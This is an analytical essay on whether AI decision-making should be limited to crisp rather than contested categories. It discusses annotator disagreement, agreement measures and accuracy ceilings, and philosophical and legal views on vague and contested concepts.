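# Restricting AI systems to decisions whose categories are clear-cut

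## The proposal and the kinds of category it tells apart

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort things into categories and act on the results. A postal service's system reads the digits of a postcode and routes the letter, a social media company's system labels posts as hate speech and removes them, and an employer's system scores video interviews and rejects applicants. People rarely disagree about whether a digit is a 7, but they often disagree about what counts as hateful or who is suited to a job. One proposal for governing these systems would let AI make decisions only where the categories are clear-cut, not where people dispute what a category means.

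A crisp category here is one whose membership can be settled by a measurement or a formal rule, so that competent people apply it the same way in nearly every case. A contested category is one whose meaning informed people dispute, and neither more facts nor more care would end their disagreement (philosophers have a related notion, the essentially contested concept). The strong form of the proposal bars AI from any part of the decision in a field with contested categories, even giving a person a score to confirm. The weak form bars only full automation, where no person is involved in the individual case. It permits decision support, where a system recommends, ranks or prepares and a person formally decides. For example, a classifier could flag a post for a moderator under the weak form but not under the strong form.

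The legal scholars Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, come close to stating the proposal. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied which outcome precedent supported and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, though sympathy had no legal bearing on the case. The judges favoured the sympathetic defendant, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done. Posner and Saran conclude that AI may be fit to judge only where rules apply mechanically and a social consensus supports applying them that way, with human judges able to review the result. This conclusion is less secure than the experimental findings because it depends on professional judges deciding better than students, and Posner and Saran concede that no objective standard shows who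 decided this case better.

*Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) leans further towards restriction and argues for the strong form. Birhane argues that a process can be automated only if people understand it completely and can run it from a fixed start to a fixed finish. People and societies keep changing and never meet these conditions, so on this view sorting them by machine fails in principle. If this argument is sound, it also counts against much ordinary bureaucracy, which sorted people by fixed rules long before computers.

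The psychologist Paul Meehl, by contrast, argued in 1954 that statistical rules predict what people will do at least as well as experts can. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reviews later evidence and finds that it supports Meehl, within limits. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) also leans against restriction, since it explores whether language models can approximate judgments of reasonableness about negligence and consent, which are among the most contested legal standards.

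### How a classifier gets its classes

A classifier is a program that assigns each item a label, the name of its class. To build one, developers collect items such as posts or scans and have annotators label them. An annotator may be a crowd worker, a specialist or an official. Where several annotators have labelled the same item, developers often keep the majority label and drop the rest. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, over many passes, so that its output for each item moves closer to the stored label. Developers hold back some labelled items, run the finished model on them, and report its accuracy:

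accuracy = test items on which the model's label matches the stored label ÷ all test items

The formula uses the stored labels as the truth. If all the annotators made the same mistake, a model that repeats it is scored as correct. If they split three to two, a model that gives the minority answer is scored as wrong, which is one reason measured accuracy can stop improving on disputed material. Today's large language models can often classify from a written instruction, with no labelled examples for the task, but measuring how often they are right still requires labels.

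Choices about labels can substantially change a model's measured accuracy. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. The team then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes, and the new model reached 92%. The second result is better only if the people choosing a landing site can do without the finer distinctions. Högberg and colleagues also point to a widely used mushroom dataset whose compilers labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous". No record survives of which species these were, so a model can be marked correct for calling a mushroom poisonous when its edibility was unknown.

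### Four kinds of category

Some categories rest on a physical measurement. For example, a courier charges extra for parcels above 20 kilograms and uses a scale to identify them. Others rest on a formal definition. A tax office can determine whether a return arrived before the deadline by applying a rule to its timestamp. Both kinds are clear-cut, though both have odd cases, such as a parcel within the scale's margin of error or a return that someone tried to file while the tax office's server was down.

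A third kind of category requires expert judgment. Pathologists use written criteria to grade a tumour by how abnormal its cells look under the microscope. They agree on what the grade is for, but two of them may put the same slide in neighbouring grades. Tumour grade therefore fits neither definition, because competent people do not apply it alike in nearly every case, but they do not dispute its meaning either. The short statement of the proposal does not cover such categories, which make up a good deal of medicine.

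The proposal is concerned with social and evaluative categories, such as hate speech or suitability for a job. Two moderators who have every relevant fact may still disagree about whether a post is hate speech, because one gives more weight to the insult and the other to free expression.

The same material can be sorted into clear-cut or disputed categories, depending on the question asked. Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, illustrate this with four pictures of animals. Annotators typically agree on whether each picture shows a cat or a dog, but tend to differ on whether the animal is calm, neutral or playful. A rule that allowed AI for images and forbade it for text would therefore not separate clear-cut categories from disputed ones.

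In a 2019 lecture, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly separated perception (face recognition, speech to text, diagnosis from scans) from automated judgment (spam, essay grading, hate speech) and the prediction of social outcomes (reoffending, job performance). He attributed the rapid progress in perception to the absence of ambiguity, since two photographs either show the same person or do not. In matters of judgment he expected some error always to remain, because reasonable people disagree about the right answer. His grouping is cruder than the four kinds above, as the case of tumour grade shows. But he marked face recognition as an ethical concern *because* it is accurate, which illustrates a point that is easy to miss in the proposal. A clear-cut category removes one objection to letting a machine decide, but objections about surveillance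 or power remain.

Högberg and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. In their view, people construct every reference label, including those that come from instruments. For instance, researchers cataloguing "fresh" craters on Mars counted only craters with an earlier image of the same spot showing no crater, so they probably labelled some recent impacts as not fresh. If human choices lie behind all labels, there is no natural border between crisp and contested categories. Most of this is compatible with the definition of a crisp category, which requires that people apply a rule alike once they have it, not that the rule be natural or wise. The figure of 20 kilograms, for example, was also somebody's choice. But the objection does show that an authority can make a contested category look crisp just by writing a rule.

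### Why two people give different labels

Label ambiguity is the degree to which competent annotators give the same item different labels, whatever the cause. The cause matters here because only one of the usual causes is a dispute about the category.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They separate annotators' errors from gaps in the instructions, gaps in the data, and differences in values or beliefs. They also describe a different kind of problem, using the wrong kind of annotator, as when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences. Borderline cases, those near the edge of a class, should be a separate category, because careful people who share a definition and have all the facts can still disagree about them. The table takes two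 of its examples, the slur and "Berlin", from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), and the skin photograph from a teaching exercise that Raumanns and colleagues ran.

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired annotator goes by keywords and does not read the sentence | Feedback, training, a second reading |
| Missing information | A post contains a slur, and nothing shows whether the writer belongs to the group it targets | More context |
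| Borderline case | A skin photograph shows an amount of hair between "some" and "a lot" | A finer scale, which creates new borders |
| Vague instruction | In "Berlin decided", the city's name stands for a government, and the guidelines do not cover that | A clearer guideline |
| Dispute over the concept | Two informed readers differ on whether mocking a religion is hatred of its believers | Only a decision about whose view counts |

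People who run labelling projects often misjudge why annotators disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, when the tasks themselves were probably unclear or impossible. A "cannot tell" option helps to separate missing information from a vague instruction. Giving the same annotator the same item again some weeks later helps to separate slips from convictions, because convictions are more likely to recur. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported such a repeat test.

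The limited evidence suggests that much of the disagreement over offensive language comes from real differences of view. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises work by Sandri and colleagues, who sorted disagreements into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity dominated. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label Reddit comments within their threads, then reviewed the apparent disagreements and often found defensible alternative readings rather than mistakes.

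In other cases, annotators disagree because of the labelling scheme. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied a task in which annotators had to assign each sentence of a commercial document a single type of persuasive claim. Nearly half of the sentences that triggered any type triggered more than one. Annotators forced to pick one type will disagree about such sentences even if they read them identically, and letting them pick more than one would remove much of the conflict. Low agreement is therefore a reason to examine a category, but it does not prove that the category is contested.

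### Measuring agreement, and what agreement leaves out

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. This share is misleadingly high when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of posts as hateful and agree on 90% of all posts. If they had labeled posts at random at those rates, they would both have said "hateful" on 1% of posts (0.1 × 0.1) and "not hateful" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would have agreed on 82% by chance alone.

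Kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The annotators agreed on 90% of posts, but their kappa was only 0.44. Out of 100 posts, both marked the same 5 as hateful, each marked another 5 that the other did not, and both judged the remaining 85 not hateful. When one annotator called a post hateful, the other agreed only half the time. If each had marked half the posts hateful and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

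Harvey and colleagues note that no settled threshold separates good kappa from bad. The literature offers at least 22 measures of this kind, many of them mathematically equivalent. It is also impossible to tell from a low kappa alone which of the five reasons produced it. Rair and colleagues tried to address this by studying each labelling criterion separately.

A high kappa is evidence that labels are reliable, but it doesn't establish that they are valid. Labels are reliable if another annotator, run or model would give the same answer, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. For example, a scale that always reads one kilogram too high gives reliable but invalid measurements.

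Models can lack reliability or validity. GPT-4o proved unreliable when Posner and Saran repeated their experiment at a later date with the same 100 seeds, the numbers meant to fix a model's random choices, and 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes a test of a hiring tool that scored applicants from video. The tool gave the same video a much higher score after the testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background, so the score was hardly a valid measure of fitness for the job. Narayanan adds that vendors of such tools advertise audits for bias but, as far as he knows, have never opened their products to independent audits of validity.

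Validity is harder to establish for a contested category, since people who dispute what "hateful" means have no agreed standard for judging it. High reliability is still easy to get. If annotators must mark a post as hateful if and only if it contains a word from a fixed list, kappa will approach 1, but people can then dispute which words belong on the list. Settling a dispute with a fixed rule is sometimes a good outcome. Legislatures set a voting age, for example, because nobody could run an election by assessing each person's maturity. But a legislature is accountable to voters for the age it picks, while a team writing labelling guidelines is usually accountable to its employer.

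### Predictions of what people will do

Many consequential systems predict how people will behave. No true label exists when the decision is made because, as AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book* observes, the outcome is still in the future. Developers train on past cases whose outcomes were recorded. The recorded event can be clear-cut even when what it stands for is not.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) compare what eight systems in use are meant to assess with what they predict. COMPAS, a tool for American courts, is meant to assess "pretrial risk" and predicts re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. ImpactPro, which picks patients for extra care, is meant to assess medical risk and predicts healthcare costs. Costs are exact to the cent but a poor guide to need, because less is spent on people with worse access to care. Re-arrest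 has a similar flaw because, as Narayanan noted in his lecture, it partly records where police make arrests. Wang and colleagues lean towards restriction and would treat every such system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids these flaws.

A rule about clear-cut categories has to specify whether it tests the recorded event or what the decision is meant to depend on. COMPAS passes only the first test. The second seems the better reading of the rule, since predicting arrest records is not the purpose of detaining a defendant.

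The law sometimes limits a decision to one measurable quantity. In New York, judges deciding bail may consider only the risk that the defendant will flee. In a 2018 study that Posner and Saran describe, Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that a statistical model could cut jailing there by 41.9% with no increase in crime. That result counts against a blanket restriction, though Posner and Saran reply that few important disputes depend on one measurable quantity.

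Recht's account of Meehl supports the same conclusion, with a similar condition. In a review of 136 comparisons, experts clearly beat the mechanical rule in fewer than 6%. All such comparisons concern questions with a short list of possible answers, machine-readable data and a score averaged over many cases. Recht argues that once everyone accepts that scoring, the statistical rule wins almost by definition. For contested categories, the main question is whether the scored outcome was the right one to care about, which these comparisons do not test.

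### Where the line could run

The restriction can apply by field, by individual case or by function. Restricting by field, as the strong form does, bars AI from making decisions in an area such as hiring or asylum. This rule is easy to state and enforce, but it also covers clear-cut questions, which nearly every field contains. An employer choosing a nurse, for example, must judge her manner with patients and also check that her licence is valid.

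Drawing the line case by case lets AI systems work in a field while sending unclear cases to people. This is usually done through abstention, in which a system declines to label a case and passes it on. A finer version divides the decision into parts. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) works out which aspects of a research paper under peer review should go to a human reviewer and which can rest on an AI assessment. It acknowledges that the model's faults may go unnoticed on the aspects no person checks, and that a model tends to repeat its errors across papers, whereas human errors vary. Contested categories add a further risk, since a model trained on majority labels may be confident about the same posts on which a minority disagrees.

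A line by function lets AI assist but reserves the decision for a person. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) takes this position for the courts, where AI would have only an auxiliary role and judges would review its recommendations critically. The weak form of the proposal combines a line by function with a line by field. German and Finnish law instead allow full automation only where an official has no discretion, meaning no legal freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes. The value of a line by function depends on the reviewer's independence. An official who confirms every score makes the decision in form only, and *When Should Humans Step In?* warns that showing people the model's reasoning can anchor their own judgment.

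## What theory says about unclear categories

When annotators disagree about an item, a system that gives it a single label must contradict some of them, however good the system is. This limits how closely any classifier can match human labels, and the limit is simple to calculate. But knowing the limit is not enough to decide whether AI should make decisions in that category, because annotators who misjudge a fact can produce the same pattern of disagreement as annotators who dispute what the category means.

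### The most a single label can match

Suppose that five annotators label every item in a test set. A tester then scores a model on each item against one of the five, drawn at random. If all five agree, the model can be sure of a match by giving their label. If they split four to one, its best choice is the label of the four, which matches the random annotator 80% of the time. On a three-to-two split the best choice matches 60% of the time. The ceiling on the model's score is the average of these majority shares:

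ceiling = average over all items of (annotators who gave the commonest label ÷ annotators who labelled the item)

The table applies this to two invented labels. Label A behaves like a crisp category and label B like a contested one.

| | Items split 5–0 | Items split 4–1 | Items split 3–2 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | 90% | 10% | none | (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 98% |
| Label B | 30% | 40% | 30% | (0.3 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 80% |

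A model that always gives the majority label reaches both ceilings exactly. The usual test compares the model's answers with the majority label, so this model scores 100% on both A and B, and the test does not show the difference between them.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) did this calculation for real datasets, using an imaginary model that always gives the majority label. It also estimated how much of the disagreement came from annotators who would have answered differently on another day. If each answer an annotator gives to a yes/no question has probability p of differing from their usual one, and they answer twice, their two answers will differ with probability 2p − 2p². For one group of disputed comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 18%.

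| Task | Ceiling on raw labels | Ceiling after removing estimated slips |
|---|---|---|
| Which meaning a word has in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Which everyday object a small picture shows | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| How adult a web page's content is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Whether an article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |

Removing slips hardly changed the figure for adult content, so nearly all of that disagreement was steady, but it changed the figure for credibility a good deal. The credibility estimate is the least reliable, because the dataset covered only 50 articles and contained no repeated questions, and Gordon and colleagues had to infer the slips from patterns in the answers.

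Ceilings on raw labels are also too high because a small panel makes opinion look more lopsided than it is. If a population divides evenly on an item, the true ceiling for that item is 50%. But five people cannot divide evenly, and the majority share would average 69% in panels of five drawn from this population and 75% in panels of three.

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) measured how much this matters for GoEmotions, a public collection of about 58,000 online comments, each labelled for emotion by three or four annotators. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the raw labels imply that any model must differ from a random annotator at least 25.8% of the time. One standard correction for small panels raises that minimum to 39.1%. A typical public classifier differed 38.8% of the time, so it had plenty of room to improve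 under the raw estimate but none under the corrected one. Careless labels inflate the minimum, and removing their estimated effect lowered the uncorrected figure to 19.7%. Inoshita claims only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

The floor also depends on how finely a scheme divides its material. When Inoshita grouped the same comments into four classes instead of seven, the two estimates fell to 22.7% and 32.8%. For single emotions, the floor ranges from 21.8% for "neutral" down to 0.3% for grief. Only about 0.3% of the labels were grief, so a model that never labeled a comment as grief would do about as well as the best possible model. A low floor for a rare class is therefore weak evidence that the class is clear.

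A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so developers set the ceiling on performance too low when they base it on agreement between two annotators, as they often have. Two annotators agree on label B for only 66% of items, but a model can match either of them for 80% on average. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators whose answers varied partly by chance and trained a simple model on them. They measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The annotators averaged 0.58 with each other, but the model averaged 0.67 with them because it always gave the likelier answer, without the random variation. The model could still score higher than the annotators did with each other when they had different thresholds for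 saying yes. It scored lower when it lacked enough of the information they relied on.

The simulation contained no true labels, only the annotators' probabilities of saying yes. A model can therefore agree with people more closely than they agree with each other even when there is no true label to find.

### One disagreement, two explanations

Suppose two annotators agree on a yes/no label for 82% of items. One explanation is that every item has a true label and each annotator independently gets it right 90% of the time. They would then both be right on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both be wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and so agree on 82%. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) treats the general case, in which annotators have different error rates and any two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If this explanation holds, a model could be more accurate than any single annotator, because the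 majority vote of five such annotators is right on 99% of items and a model could learn to reproduce it.

The other explanation is that no true label exists. On every item, 90% of people favour one answer and 10% favour the other, so two people drawn at random again agree on 82% of items. In this case, a model can match at most 90% of people's answers, and there is no other standard for judging whether it is right.

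The labels and the model's scores look the same whether or not there is a fact about the right answer. In both cases, a model that always gives the majority answer matches a random annotator 90% of the time. The other 10% of labels are mistakes if there is a fact, but if there is none, they come from people whom the decision overrules.

The ceiling can also be lower than 90%. If people are unanimous on 64% of items and evenly split on the rest, two of them still agree on 82% of items, but no model can match a random person more than 82% of the time. Asking more people about each item can reveal whether disagreement is concentrated in this way, but not why they disagree, since a hard question of fact can divide people as evenly as a dispute over values.

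*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes that each item has a true label, even if nobody knows it. The paper proves that the average annotator's accuracy cannot exceed roughly the square root of the average agreement between annotators, as long as one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right. If annotators agree 82% of the time, the limit is about 91%. The paper also proves that, under a further condition, a model's true accuracy is at least as high as how often it matches the majority label. In this example, a model that matched the majority on 95% of items would therefore be more accurate than the average annotator, and showing this would not require knowing the true labels. The paper concludes that several models for judging sentiment, and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, were probably already more accurate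 than the average annotator.

The further condition is that, where the majority label is wrong, the model must be more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. On a yes/no question, this means being right about most of the items that the majority got wrong. This is demanding, because a model trained on majority labels will tend to repeat their mistakes. Both proofs also assume that a true label exists, so they cannot be evidence that one does. It is open to doubt whether the sentiment of a review has a true label.

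If there is no true label, a model that beats annotators is only better at predicting popular opinion. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a language model that predicted the consensus emotion in a dataset better than 87% of the people whose labels made up that consensus. Kucharski points out that this did not mean the model had learned a general theory of emotion.

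Choosing between the explanations requires evidence other than the labels, which a later outcome sometimes provides. When two radiologists disagree about a shadow on a scan, a biopsy can settle the question, but no comparable test will show whether a post was hateful. Hiring falls in between, because an employer can see the performance only of the people it hired, and usually through a manager's rating, which is another label.

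A better instrument can also settle a disagreement, as a scale does when two people guess a parcel's weight differently. For emotion, the person's own account may serve this purpose, though people sometimes misreport or misunderstand what they feel. Inoshita warns that the ceiling for GoEmotions describes what a particular group of readers said about written comments. It does not show that emotions are unknowable, and a model with more information than the text provides could exceed it.

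Where neither is available, annotators can discuss the items. If one points out a sentence that the others missed and they change their labels, the others had made an error. If each can state the other side's reasons fairly and still disagrees, they are more likely to be disagreeing about the category. But annotators can also agree out of deference or fatigue, so giving the same items to several separate groups is a stronger test. Groups that independently reach the same answer are probably responding to something in the items. If each group reaches a different consensus, its members may just be following whoever is most persuasive. Asking the same annotator again reveals momentary slips but does not rule out a mistake the annotator makes every time.

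### Concepts that people keep disputing

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie developed the idea of a dispute that evidence cannot end. His examples included art, democracy and social justice, each a complex achievement that people value. People who admire the same examples of such an achievement give different weight to its parts. Each side knows that others use the word differently and can give reasons for its own use. Gallie held that these disputes can be reasonable even though no argument will settle them, and that the rivalry may improve the thing in dispute.

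Merit fits this description well. Two members of a hiring panel may admire the same colleague, one for her results and the other for how much she achieved with little help, and then rank the next two candidates in opposite orders. Hate speech fits less well because people condemn it, though they do weigh its parts differently. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. We would expect this of a contested concept, but a poor definition could have had the same result.

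Emotion hardly fits the description of a contested category. Whether a smiling applicant is happy is uncertain mainly because a face may be poor evidence of a feeling, not because people disagree about values. The applicant may well know the answer. Lists of contested categories thus tend to mix disputes over values with weak measurements. Better evidence could in principle improve a weak measurement, so a ban on emotion recognition needs a different justification from a ban on scoring merit.

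What someone deserves depends on what one takes justice to be. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, distinguish six Western conceptions of justice by what people are owed, who is owed it and on what basis. They then imagine how each conception would redesign COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts. A system built on free-market justice would set a price for liberty and process the payment, much as American bail already does for defendants awaiting trial. It would not predict reoffending. A socialist design would start from the needs that detention disrupts, such as earning a living and keeping a home. Few people would want a court to work purely on either principle, but the thought experiment shows that a developer who chooses to predict reoffending has taken a position on what detention is for,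 even if the predictions are perfect.

Gallie's argument implies that evidence cannot establish one label as correct. This is compatible with letting a machine apply a label that a legitimate body has chosen. The argument supports a restriction on AI only with the added premise that fixing the label would cut short a debate worth having. A classifier that applies one reading of "hateful" to millions of posts does cut the debate short for those posts. So does a manual that thousands of human moderators must follow, and a company can revise either one.

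### Cases that the rule-makers did not foresee

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules, even undisputed ones, have an "open texture", meaning that their words plainly cover some cases and leave others unsettled. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car. Whether it covers a child's electric toy car depends on how one weighs quiet in the park against children's pleasure, and lawmakers who never thought of toy cars did not weigh the two. Hart concluded that an official facing such a case has to make a choice.

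On Hart's account, even crisp categories have unsettled edges, and most fields contain many plain cases. Both points favour sorting individual cases between AI and people over closing whole fields to AI, provided that a system can recognise which cases are plain. In a 1958 reply to an earlier version of Hart's argument, Lon Fuller showed why this may be difficult. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is doubtful that the ban on vehicles should keep it out. A classifier that measured only how well the word "vehicle" fitted would classify the truck with high confidence and would not refer the case to a person.

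Ronald Dworkin rejected Hart's view that judges in such cases choose freely among answers the law leaves open. He imagined Hercules, a judge of unlimited ability, who could work out which answer best fits and justifies the law as a whole. If Dworkin is right, judges who disagree about a hard case may be like the annotators who are each right 90% of the time, in that a correct answer exists and some of them have missed it. A machine could then in principle come closer to that answer than they do, but nobody has a list of Hercules's answers to test it against.

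Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) presents a recent argument that applies Hart's concern directly to language models. Eric Alston and William Lehr name three features that make a legal case hard:

- Novelty: social or technological change creates facts that the law did not anticipate.
- Imprecision: everyone accepts the facts, but the legal standard does not determine on which side of the line they fall.
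- Incommensurability: the judge must weigh interests that have no common measure.

Alston and Lehr trace all three to one problem. An algorithm can weigh evidence only against values that somebody has already fixed, and deciding a hard case means choosing those values. They hold that better models will not change this. If a model does decide such a case, they argue, the people who design and govern the system make the political choice instead of the judge.

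The argument is weakest when it rests on novelty alone. A capable model can compare a new device with older ones and argue for either reading of a statute, as a lawyer would. The arguments from imprecision and incommensurability are harder to answer because they concern authority more than skill. A model may write an excellent defence of privacy over public safety in a particular case, but readers can still ask who gave it the power to choose. The same reasoning limits Alston and Lehr's case for restriction, because routine cases do not raise the question of authority. They accept that AI can help judges in those cases and can reduce bias and inconsistency more widely. They reserve only the decisive judgment in hard cases for people, so their position supports dividing up the cases within a field.

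### People who react to their labels

Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, pointed out that people, unlike quarks, respond to being classified. In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995) and related work, he described how a classification can change the people it describes. Patients who receive a diagnosis learn what others expect of such patients. Some start to behave that way and others organise against the description, and experts then have to revise it to fit the changed patients. One of his main examples was multiple personality.

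Birhane describes similar loops in automated prediction. Police sent to a district because of a crime forecast record more offences there, which then seem to confirm the forecast. Traffic predictions change which roads drivers take, and recommendations shape the tastes they are supposed to predict. Birhane cites Perdomo and colleagues, who call this "performative prediction". In such cases, a model's later accuracy is poor evidence because the model helped produce the outcome.

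Loops also occur with clear-cut categories. Someone whose parcel weighs 21 kilograms may repack it as two lighter ones to avoid the surcharge that starts at 20 kilograms. But each new parcel is below the limit, so the category still measures what it did before. By contrast, an applicant who learns that a video-scoring system favours bookshelves in the background can add one and raise her score without becoming better at the job. Hacking's argument therefore applies most strongly to labels that people can change without changing what the labels stand for.

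A loop does not require a machine either, since the experts in Hacking's examples were human. Automation can make a loop faster and more uniform, because one system may classify the applicants of a thousand employers. That is a reason to re-examine such a system often, and to make some decisions without it so that its effect can be measured. It supports a complete ban only where the loop does serious harm and nobody can interrupt it.

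### Tasks to keep from computers however capable they are

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, defended a more absolute limit. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could perform them. He objected most strongly to replacing people, such as judges and psychiatrists, in tasks that call for respect, understanding or love. His colleague John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer, and Weizenbaum considered the question obscene.

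No improvement in performance could answer this objection, so it will keep its force for those who share its premise. But it does not depend on unclear categories. Weizenbaum's reason for wanting a human judge would be just as strong where the judge only applies a clear rule, such as a fixed sentence. He would therefore restrict AI based on the relationship involved, whereas the proposal restricts it based on how clear the categories are. Someone who cares more about an impartial answer than about a judge's understanding can also reject his premise, and he offers little to persuade them.

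In an argument that concerns categories, Birhane says people are never finished, and so can never be fully understood or automated. The argument draws on the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers, who held that compressing a complex system always loses something. A perfect model of a person would have to be as complex as the person. Birhane concludes that precisely predicting individual behaviour is impossible in principle, even with more data or computing power.

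This conclusion is narrower than it first appears, because useful classification does not require a perfect model. Birhane accepts that a portrait and a shop mannequin can each be a good model of a human being for some purpose. Birhane also accepts that people have habits, that not all machine classification is wrong, and that statistical prediction of people's general behaviour is sometimes possible. That is enough for an insurer or a hospital planner. Birhane supports the stronger claim with a study by Salganik and colleagues, in which the best models for predicting the lives of children from vulnerable families barely beat a simple benchmark. That result fits Birhane's theory, but it could also mean that the researchers lacked the right data.

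Birhane also argues that models trained on past data reproduce its patterns, which mostly harms people whom institutions have already treated badly. For example, Amazon abandoned a hiring tool in 2018 after finding that it discriminated against women. Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men. This objection is serious, and evidence can confirm or weaken it for each system. It also applies to clear-cut categories, such as whether an applicant's CV resembles those of past recruits.

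### Whether vague words have hidden boundaries

All these arguments depend on some view of what happens at the edge of a category. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) links three theories of such vagueness to different approaches to building AI.

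Epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defended in the 1990s, holds that an unclear category has a sharp but unknown boundary. Some exact number of grains makes a heap, although nobody can say which. Dobbe and colleagues see a similar outlook in researchers who want machines to learn human preferences from behaviour, as though complete preferences were there to be discovered. They object that the relevant behaviour may be rare, and that collecting data on it may require surveillance.

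Epistemicism holds that borderline cases do have right answers, which would undercut one reason for keeping machines away from them. But it would help developers very little, because a boundary that nobody can locate cannot provide labels for testing whether a model has found it. The theory also leaves disputes over values largely unresolved. As Dobbe and colleagues explain, epistemicists hold that people who apply one word differently are either ignorant of the boundary or talking about different things. Two moderators may have different concepts of hate speech, each with its own sharp boundary, and somebody would still have to decide which concept the platform should enforce.

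A second theory, ontic incomparabilism, holds that there is no basis in the world for preferring one boundary to another, even for someone who knew every fact. Dobbe and colleagues associate it with critics who refuse some systems altogether, a position close to the strong form of the proposal. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can produce a fairer arrangement. An employer that refuses to use a scoring system still has to choose among applicants.

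According to the third theory, semantic indeterminism, the boundary depends on agreement within a community. Greeks and Persians could draw the line around "heap" in different places without either being mistaken. The majority-share ceiling assumes that the item is the model's only input. Suppose that two equally large communities give the same labels to 80% of posts and opposite labels to the rest, and that everyone within each community agrees. A single label for each post matches a random person at most 90% of the time, but a model that was also given the person's community could match everyone. A platform could use such a model to filter what each user sees, but it would not help with a decision that has to be the same for everybody, such as whether to delete a post or grant asylum.

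Dobbe and colleagues conclude that no formal method can remove these choices. They want the people affected by a system to have a continuing say in how developers specify it, including a way to register dissent. This approach suits a public agency better than a company with users in many countries, and it leaves open whose view prevails when people can't agree.

### Making a vague term precise

One practical response to unclear categories is to stipulate a precise boundary. A legislature can replace "driving at an excessive speed" with "driving above 55 miles per hour", so that a camera can identify offenders. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow used this example in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) to compare rules, which fix the law's content in advance, with standards, which leave it to whoever judges the case.

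Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply and make it harder for people to know in advance what is lawful. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often the situation arises. If a rule costs €100,000 more to draft than a standard but saves €2 in every case, the savings cover the extra cost after 50,000 cases. By this reasoning, a tax authority or a large platform should write many rules, and an agency that handles twelve unusual mergers a year should rely more on standards.

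A simple rule draws the line somewhat arbitrarily. Under a 55 mph limit, a careful driver at 56 on an empty road breaks the law, while a reckless one at 54 in fog may not. Kaplow pointed out that this arbitrariness comes from the rule's simplicity, not from fixing its content in advance, since a rule can include exceptions for fog and traffic. Computers make complicated rules easier to apply, which strengthens the case for stipulation. But language models also make standards easier to apply, because they can assess "excessive speed" from a description of the road. That weakens Kaplow's reason for preferring rules in high-volume work. It also makes it tempting to leave a standard vague and let the model fill in its content without anyone's approval.

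Legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman expect AI to push courts towards codified justice and away from discretionary moral judgment. They expect the largest effects in areas such as criminal justice, where people have valued that discretion most. On this view, the convenience of automation may change what people think justice requires, so stipulation is more than a technical preparation for automation.

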